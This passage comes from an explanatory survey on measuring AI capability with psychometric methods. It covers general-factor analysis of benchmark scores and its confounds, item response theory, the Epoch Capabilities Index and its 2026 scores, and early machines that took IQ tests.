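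A strong factor also does not guarantee that the tests cover everything one would call general. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variance, which it calls a creativity factor. The factor persisted after the researchers controlled for differences in fluid reasoning. A set of only creativity tests can thus produce as dominant a factor as a much broader set, and the factor's name comes from the researchers' choice of tests.

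For people, the choice of tests matters little. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. There is less evidence that this holds for models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all verbal or mathematical, so their general factor may be general only across text-based tasks.

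### Skills that rise together over time

Two unrelated skills can correlate across models if both improve over time. Suppose developers work on programming and writing separately, and both get better every year. If, across all models, the yearly trend contributes a variance of 4 to each score and everything else contributes an independent variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models with the same release date, the trend adds no variance, so the correlation is 0.

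With five such skills, each pair correlated at 0.8, the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 84% of the variance, more than Zhu found in real data. A high share of variance on the first component is therefore weak evidence for a general ability when the sample spans several years.

The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyse only how far each model lies above or below it. In the invented example, this would reduce the correlation to 0. When Krakauer did it for the 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. When Zhu did the same with a three-factor model, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

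Separate skills that improve along a common trend therefore cannot explain all of the correlation, though subtracting a straight line may not remove the whole trend. The models in Krakauer's data improved faster after mid-2024, and if scores on all the benchmarks sped up together, they will still share a curve after the line is subtracted. Comparing models from a single short period avoids this problem. Krakauer's data included two such periods, each with seven models that had complete scores. The first component explained 92% of the variance in one period and 77% in the other. Both results passed parallel analysis, but seven models is a very small sample.

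Whether to remove the trend depends on the purpose. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both increase with age. A psychologist looking for a common mental ability would compare children of the same age, and a researcher looking for one in models should compare models from the same date. But a measure of progress has to keep the trend, because it is supposed to record improvement from year to year. Zhu likewise warns against treating the trend as noise.

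### Model size

Models released on the same date still differ in size, which researchers usually measure in parameters. A laboratory may release a large model and a cheaper, smaller one on the same day, and the smaller one will probably be worse at everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, with the largest gains up to about 10 billion parameters.

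Kearns studied how to control for model size in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The simpler of two methods predicts each task score from the logarithm of model size and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some, but far from all, of the common variation.

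The other method builds size into the factor model. An ordinary factor model explains scores by abilities. Kearns adds an earlier step in which size influences the abilities, so that two models of the same size can still differ in ability. This version also transforms the scores, because percentages crowd together near the maximum and near the level of guessing. On a yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50%, the transformed score is proportional to:

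ln[(score − 0.5) ÷ (1 − score)]

A rise from 75% to 80% then counts as 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.81, about twice as much.

In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size and that adding size removed it. But Kearns also tested a version with the transformed scores and without size, and the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size therefore changed little, which suggests that the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. In both versions, the three factors still correlated with size.

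Another of Kearns's experiments counts against the idea that the general factor is just size. Kearns left out one task at a time, then predicted the highest fifth of the scores on it from models' results on the other tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 with ability scores from the new model, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance, but a model's results on other tasks clearly contain a great deal of information that its size does not.

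Removing the effect of size can also remove part of the ability that the researcher wants to find, if extra parameters make a model better at learning in general. The adjusted correlation shows only whether models of equal size still differ consistently. This adjustment is hard to make for today's leading models, since most developers don't publish the number of parameters. Zhu used release date instead, and found that among models whose training compute was known, compute added little once the effect of date was removed.

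### Shared data and near-duplicates

Krakauer suggests that models' scores may correlate because developers train them on much of the same internet text. Text that every model has seen cannot produce a correlation by itself, because correlations come from differences between models. But some developers have more or better text than others, which could raise their models' scores on many unrelated subjects. Some training sets may also include more of the test questions. A model that had memorised parts of five benchmarks would score well on all five and strengthen the general factor.

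Many open models are slightly altered copies of a few originals, which also makes the sample look larger than it is. If every row of a response matrix appears three times, the correlations don't change, but parallel analysis treats the sample as three times as large and sets a lower threshold. With four benchmarks, Krakauer's threshold for the largest eigenvalue was 2.56 for seven models and 1.81 for 22. Adding copies could therefore make a chance result look significant.

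Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores or very similar names. Their results for the remaining 591 closely matched those for larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which suggests that obvious copies did not produce the factor. But models with different names can descend from the same original model. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Each of Zhu's 96 rows is a configuration of a model, so the same model can appear several times with different levels of reasoning effort. If more effort raises all of a model's scores, that setting alone will add to the general factor.

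### Why a factor cannot give a level

Factor analysis describes differences among systems, so it cannot determine how capable any one of them is. Adding 20 points to every score leaves all the correlations and eigenvalues unchanged. Researchers can calculate a factor score for each model, but it only gives the model's position relative to the others in the sample. Krakauer rescaled these scores so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, got 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 100. The 100 does not mean that o1-preview had reached a limit.

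Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models lack, just as it misses abilities that all people share. Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 questions from their analysis because every model had answered them incorrectly. Those questions may be the most important for future progress.

"General intelligence" consequently has two meanings that are easy to confuse. For Hendrycks and colleagues it is a level, that of a well-educated adult. Ilić and Gignac prefer to use the term for the pattern of positive correlations, which can exist at any level. Krakauer goes further and argues that if AI is approaching general intelligence, a single component should come to account for performance across tasks. Two invented groups of four models show why this does not follow:

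| | Scores on test 1 | Scores on test 2 | Correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early models | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1 | 100% |
| Later models | 95, 95, 97, 97 | 95, 97, 95, 97 | 0 | 50% |

The later models do much better on both tests, and each does about equally well on the two. The component's share of the variance fell only because the remaining differences are small and unrelated.

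This matters for the "fall of G" in Krakauer's title. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from the period after that. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as laboratories moved from building larger models to adding long reasoning and tool use.

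The 64% is too uncertain to support this. With seven models and four benchmarks, shuffled scores give a share of 64% or more in one case out of 20, and with only four models this would happen more often. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. The earlier drop is also uncertain. If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.8, samples of seven models will typically give correlations from about 0.1 to 0.97. Saturation could also lower the share, since scores near the maximum can't differ much.

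Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the first component is removed, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing a principal component produces negative correlations even without a trade-off. In the example with ten models, all three tests are equally related, yet they correlate at −0.5 after the first component is subtracted. For five such tests, the figure is −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24, almost exactly what the calculation alone would produce.

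The scores adjusted for release date are better evidence of some structure below the general factor. School arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming, and competition mathematics at 0.86 with graduate-level science, but school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. These differences suggest two groups of skills, though the sample is again only 19 models. All the correlations are positive, so they do not suggest that improving one group harms the other.

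### One cause or overlapping processes

A factor that passes all these checks could still come either from Spearman's single source, which he compared to mental energy, or from the many small, overlapping processes that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916.

Suppose there are 100 such processes and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 on average, so their scores will correlate at 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. Tests that depend on a single cause with loadings of 0.77 would have the same correlations. In both cases, the correlation matrix for three tests has eigenvalues of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so factor analysis cannot distinguish the two explanations.

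In a language model, the small processes might include parsing a question, recalling a fact, keeping track of quantities and following formatting instructions. Krakauer proposes looking for a real mechanism by checking whether the same benchmarks group together in different periods. The results were mixed. With the general component removed, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next. Even stable groups would not establish that a mechanism is real, because laboratories might keep training the same skills together.

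Experiments can do more to distinguish the two explanations, which predict different effects when someone changes a model. Strengthening a single common cause would raise all three scores. Improving one of Thomson's 100 processes would raise only the scores on tests that use it. On average, all three tests would use about 22% (0.6³) of the processes, and improving most of the others would raise only one or two scores.

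The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues offers weak evidence of such uneven effects. Some of the models it covered had received instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Tuning correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor, so the tuned models tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse. This is a comparison between different models rather than an experiment, so the tuned models may have differed in other ways. But a change in one common cause could not by itself move the two factors in opposite directions.

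A research team faces the same issue whenever it modifies a model. A correlation of 0.8 between two tests across hundreds of models means that a model with a high score on one probably has a high score on the other, but a change that raises the first score may not raise the second. If Thomson's explanation is closer to the truth, a team that tests only programming after each change could raise the model's programming score for months without making it better at anything else.

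## Putting models and tests on one scale with item response theory

A factor score ranks a model only against others in its sample, and the usual calculation requires every model in the sample to have taken the same tests. These limits make it hard to track progress over years with factor scores. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. They solve it with item response theory (IRT), which puts the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions on the same scale.

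### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) by about 2.7.

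Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do. A badly worded question, for instance, may trip up both. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
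| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A question with a discrimination of 2 is very good at separating systems just above its difficulty from systems just below it. It is much less useful for comparing systems that are all well above or all well below that difficulty, because almost all of them get it right or almost all get it wrong.

Even a test-taker with very low ability sometimes guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test, so the three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of a correct answer. Suppose a question has four options, a minimum of 25% and a discrimination of 1. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty then has a chance of 25% + 75% × 0.73, or 80%, of answering correctly.

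### Estimating abilities from answers

Fitting an IRT model means finding the abilities and question properties that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a system correctly answers Rasch questions of difficulty −1 and 0 but misses one of difficulty 1. If its ability were 0, the probability of these answers would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27. If its ability were 2, the probability would be 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.23. The best estimate is 0.8, which gives the highest probability, 0.86 × 0.69 × 0.55 = 0.33.

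In real data, the difficulties are unknown too. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a common method that starts with rough guesses for the abilities and the question properties. It improves the abilities while holding the question properties fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the values settle. A system that answers everything correctly has no best ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits its answers better. Researchers either assume that extreme abilities are unlikely or leave such systems out.

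Under the Rasch model, two systems that answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. The two-parameter model gives more weight to questions with high discrimination, so two equally accurate systems can receive different estimates (*Position*, 2025). Suppose three questions have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A system that misses only the last question has an estimated ability of 1.35, while one that misses only the first has an estimated ability of −0.19. This difference is reasonable only if the researchers have estimated the discriminations accurately.

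The answers alone don't determine the scale's zero point or, in the two-parameter model, its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit. They might set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, or assign fixed values to two well-known models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, an ability of 0 doesn't mean no ability, and an ability of 4 isn't twice an ability of 2.

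### Comparing systems that took different tests

Here is the smallest example of linking, which means putting separate tests on one scale:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% | not tested |
| System B | 50% | 73% |
| System C | not tested | 50% |

Suppose the Rasch model holds and all the questions within a test are equally difficult. A scored 73% on test 1, so its ability is one unit above that test's difficulty. B scored 50%, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, and A leads B by one unit. By the same reasoning, B leads C by one unit on test 2. A therefore leads C by two units, although they never took the same test. Test 1 is also one unit harder than test 2, since test 1's difficulty equals B's ability and test 2's difficulty equals C's.

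Researchers can check the result, because it predicts scores that nobody has measured yet. A should get 88% on test 2, and C should get 27% on test 1.

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommended IRT for AI partly because, it argues, systems remain comparable when they take different questions. If so, frequent new tests matter less. But in the example, the comparison between A and C depends on B. If a fault in the harness lowered B's score on test 2 from 73% to 60%, B's lead over C would fall to 0.4 units and A's lead over C to 1.4, although neither A nor C had changed. Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If test 1 covers programming, test 2 covers medicine and B is a medical specialist, C will appear further behind A than it should.

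Ordinary sampling error also builds up along the chain. With 100 questions per test, the typical error is 0.30 units in A's lead over B and 0.43 in its lead over C. Having many systems take both tests remedies all of these problems, because the comparison no longer depends on a single system.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. The central equation is the two-parameter model with a benchmark score in place of the chance of answering one question:

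score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because question-level results are unavailable for many of them.

They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to link the benchmarks. They then chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

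On this scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For a benchmark like WinoGrande, the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93%, a small difference. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. Because both benchmarks are on the same scale, the easy one can separate old models and the hard one can separate new ones.

The capability of frontier models (those that set a record when they came out) rose by 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54 and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, although all the subsets came from the same collection, which probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

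When the model is fitted to whole-benchmark scores, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles the weight of its questions, although no answer has changed. The hardest benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can't tell whether a benchmark is slightly or far beyond them. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Question-level results would help with the weighting. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them because they also let researchers check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or partly reflects answer formats and leaked questions.

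### An estimate of algorithmic progress

Models improve because developers use more computation and because they learn to use it more efficiently. The two usually happen together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues separated them with a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k is the benefit of extra computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in computation. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, so ten times as much computation adds 0.168 × 2.3 = 0.39 units of capability.

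Fixing k gives a value of b for each model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would need exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year.

This estimate is very uncertain, because k comes from only 12 models and small differences in it have large effects. k is 0.20 for the Llama 2 family, which implies a fourfold improvement a year, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which implies a twentyfold improvement. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Estimating k from all models with known training computation gives about a threefold improvement, but that value of k probably includes some of the benefit of better methods. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of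 computation at every scale, and there were too few data to test that.

### The latest scores

Epoch AI has since changed the way it fits the index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version is Bayesian, meaning that it gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets both the zero point and the unit. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, show what the slopes mean on this scale. They are equally difficult, at 145.4 points:

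| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI-1 (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

These are some of the models that set records, with the values that Epoch AI published from its data of September 1, 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
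| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had advanced by about 6 points a year.

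*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra on November 11, 2026. The September trend line reaches 168 at that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range. One such model is weak evidence that progress has sped up again, particularly because the scale may have shifted since September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, as the leaders of the index, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

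Scores change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, even for models with no new results. Lee's earlier article, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 points instead of 169. The three-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the current rate, so comparisons between models should use scores from the same version of the index.

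Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models, so the intervals widen with distance from those two. A weak open model from 2023 scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. The interval for Claude Fable 5 covers 6.4 points, or between five and six months of progress. Models share some of this uncertainty, so the order of two leading models can be clearer than it looks from their overlapping intervals. Still, a laboratory could hardly use the index to judge whether last week's change to a model had helped.

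The shared scale is better suited to tracking the field over years, although sudden changes are hard to identify quickly. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, they usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the same method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

### Do equal gaps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and states that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the narrow sense that ten more points always multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. On ARC-AGI-1, which has a slope of 0.21, that factor is exp(2.1), or about 8. The gain in percentage points still depends on the starting position. A model ten points below the difficulty of ARC-AGI-1 scores 11%, and successive ten-point gains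 raise its score to 50%, 89% and 98.5%.

Even the equal multiplication of odds comes from the choice of equation. If Epoch AI instead published a number, X, that doubles with every ten points on the present scale, and rewrote the equation to use it, every predicted score would stay the same. GPT-5 would then have four times the X of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and steady progress of 14 points a year would become exponential growth by a factor of 2.6 a year. Benchmark scores cannot show which version has the "real" units, because both fit them equally well. Ho and colleagues also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well.

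The models would be in the same order on either scale, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the scale, and so does any claim that progress has doubled in speed. Epoch AI's comparison of 14 points a year with 6 is correct in its own units, but it doesn't establish that AI gained intelligence 2.3 times as fast on some natural scale.

A gap between two scores is easier to interpret when it corresponds to something outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If a model at 130 could handle 15-minute tasks, one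 at 140 could handle one-hour tasks and one at 150 four-hour tasks. Each ten-point gain would multiply the time horizon by four, but the first would add 45 minutes and the second would add three hours.

### Too few models for too many questions

Item response theory needs many test-takers to estimate a question's difficulty and many questions to estimate a test-taker's ability. A national exam may have 50 questions and 100,000 pupils, but AI evaluations often have more questions than models. The MMLU-Pro matrix, for example, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. Takayama and Shimizu report that *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this imbalance can make results unreliable, as can abilities that don't follow a bell curve.

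In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in a question's estimated properties fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it requires four times as many models. Asking the same model the same question again can reduce the noise in its answer, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

The shortage is worse when abilities are skewed, as on a leaderboard with hundreds of weak models and only a few strong ones. If a question is at the level of the best model, a model four units below that level has a 2% chance of answering it correctly, so we learn little about the question's exact difficulty from its failure. On the standard measure of statistical information, P × (1 − P), about 14 such models provide as much information as one model with an even chance. Even a large response matrix can therefore contain very little information about its hardest questions.

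Takayama and Shimizu's remedy is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. Suppose two models both choose the right option, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 40%, with 20% on each of the three wrong options. Ordinary scoring gives each model one point, but the probabilities show that the second was much less sure. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with ordinary right-or-wrong scores improved the estimates of the questions' properties slightly more than adding another 100 models with ordinary scores. But adding a few models with ordinary scores to a group with probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight.

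The simulations assumed that both kinds of data measure the same thing, and real data cast doubt on that. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of MMLU results, covering 6,544 models, of which 22 appeared in both. The estimated abilities of the same models tended to be higher when based on right-or-wrong scores than on probabilities. The example above suggests why, since a probability of 40% on the right option counts as 0.4 in one collection and as a full point in the other. When they scored the probabilities as right or wrong, most of the difference in average scores disappeared. Probabilities are unavailable for many leading models anyway, because their developers don't publish them or the models reason at length before they answer.

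The combined data also contained many questions that barely separated the models. Of 270 questions in high school mathematics, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. The mathematics questions were very hard for most models in these older collections, but a question that nearly every model gets wrong can still become informative once stronger models arrive.

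### When one number hides different strengths

Both the Rasch and two-parameter models assume that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every question. A strong general factor doesn't guarantee this, because differences on individual questions can cancel out in the totals. The same can happen across benchmarks. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version.

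Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for such differences in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method, the latent space item response model, extends the Rasch model by placing each language model and question on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between them from the usual difference between ability and difficulty. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1.5, a language model at a distance of 0.5 from the question has a 73% chance of answering correctly, while an equally able one at a distance of 2.5 has a 27% chance.

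Questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. In a navigation task, where the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the start, the 145 questions with the answer "No" formed one group and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. Two versions of the same small model got similar scores, 109 and 113 out of 250, on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but those scores partly reflected biases toward different answer letters. One version was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

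Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from such tendencies and removed that amount from its score. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 questions moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

This doesn't show that the new ranking is right. A model may do better on "No" questions because it tends to say no, but those questions may also require a different kind of reasoning. The scoring method seems to account for part of the pattern. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, the grouping was stronger when researchers scored the letter of an option than when they scored its full text. Changing the scoring is therefore an easy first remedy. Ranking hundreds of models with similar totals is unreliable anyway, since a tiny change in score can move a model many places.

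The map could be more useful than the ranking for a team deciding what to fix. A model that fails when the answer is C needs different training from one that cannot follow a series of steps, and the usual ability score doesn't distinguish the two.

### Translated questions

A test developer who has estimated the difficulty of each question in English might want to reuse those values for a translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether this works. They gave 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 questions on other subjects in seven languages to 103 models. They then fitted IRT separately for each language.

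Difficulty carried over only in part between languages. On the arithmetic problems, the average correlation between the difficulty rankings in two languages was 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Within each language, discriminations estimated from two halves of the sample agreed strongly, so the small number of models doesn't fully explain this low correlation.

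The changes were concentrated in particular questions. Some arithmetic problems had nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved almost the full length of the ranking. Science questions were more stable than questions in other fields, possibly because facts and formulas depend less on wording.

These results suggest that researchers can link languages by finding the questions whose relative difficulty changes least, using them to align the scales, and then checking every other question for an unusual shift. Dhar and colleagues did this with the most stable quarter of the questions. A developer who skips these checks could mistake a clumsy translation for a weakness in the models. Measurement invariance, the condition that a test works the same way in two groups, can therefore fail between two language versions of one test, even before anyone compares machines with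 people.

### Systems that learn during the test

IRT normally assigns each test-taker one ability for the whole test. This is reasonable for a model that answers every question in a new conversation, since nothing it learns from one question can help with the next, but not for an agent that keeps notes between tasks or for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, where each level builds on the ones before.

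Suppose a system faces 20 tasks, each with a difficulty of 1. It starts with an ability of 0, and halfway through it learns something that raises its ability to 2. It should succeed on about 27% of the first ten tasks and 73% of the rest, or 50% overall. The Rasch model would then estimate its ability as 1, the same as for a system that had an ability of 1 throughout and learned nothing. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, so by his definition the estimate leaves out the most important difference between the two systems.

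The order of the tasks can also distort the difficulty estimates. If every system gets the same tasks last, those tasks will appear easier than they are, because the systems have had practice. A test designer can give each system the tasks in a different random order and let ability in the model depend on how many tasks the system has already done. This gives separate estimates of starting ability and rate of improvement. It takes more data than estimating a single ability, and each system has to start with no memory of earlier attempts.

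### Shorter benchmarks

Once researchers know the properties of the questions, they can leave most of them out of a test. A question provides the most information when the test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. In the two-parameter model, information also rises with the square of the discrimination, so a well-matched question with twice the discrimination provides four times as much information. In adaptive testing, a computer uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question, so a strong model gets few easy ones.

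In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, Gignac and Ilić (2025) used the answers of 591 language models to select about 60 questions each from GSM8K, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, a test in which models choose a sensible continuation of a text. Scores on these fixed, short versions correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full benchmarks.

A correlation of 0.90 is high enough for a rough ranking of models that differ widely, but it is less useful for comparing similar ones because it leaves 19% of the variation in full scores unexplained. If a model answers about half of 60 ordinary questions correctly, the typical error in its score is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 questions. Giving the same 60 questions to two versions of a model cancels some of this error, but detecting an improvement of one or two points would still require a longer test.

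The choice of IRT model also affects how well a short test works. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the questions in their multi-subject benchmark and used it to rank AI models left out of the fitting. With the Rasch model, this ranking correlated almost perfectly with the ranking from all the questions. With the three-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.69. The three-parameter model fitted the original answers better, but its selection of questions depended partly on their discrimination, which is hard to estimate from about 100 AI models.

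Short tests also make it practical to give people and machines the same questions. People can answer 60 questions in one session, but few would sit through the thousands in a typical AI benchmark.

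## Comparing AI scores with human IQ

When people and machines answer the same questions, the machine's result can be reported as an IQ. A teacher who hears that a child has an IQ of 130 expects the child to do well at many things the test didn't include, and someone who hears the same about a chatbot may expect the same of it. AI researchers have given intelligence tests to machines since the 1960s and still disagree about whether the scores support such expectations.

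### The first machines to take the tests

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that answered a common type of test question: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these? At about the same time, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote a program that completed series of letters. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about 30 such programs and found that the earliest researchers mainly wanted to understand how people solve the problems.

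In 1964 Bert Green proposed using intelligence tests to measure the intelligence of machines. The idea led to little work in AI for almost four decades. Bringsjord and Schimanski revived it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003) under the name "Psychometric AI", the project of building systems that perform at least solidly on every established, validated test of mental ability. The program ANALOGY could answer only one kind of question, so they preferred broad tests such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose tasks range from arranging blocks to explaining why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

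Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, mastered Block Design, a Wechsler task in which the test-taker arranges coloured blocks to match a pattern. PERI worked out the solution in under a second and assembled it with a mechanical arm. It also solved a harder commercial puzzle that could take a clever person half an hour. Bringsjord and Schimanski expected that a machine able to pass all the established tests could do many other things. But PERI used an algorithm written for block puzzles, and its builders had to start on different methods for the next task, putting jumbled pictures in order to tell a story.

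### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) showed how little a machine might need to get an average score. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It recognised each type of question by its format and then applied a fixed rule, so a small change in the format could make it fail. For a series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it checked whether the numbers followed one of a few common patterns. To find letters that complete one word and begin another, it tried every possibility in the word list.

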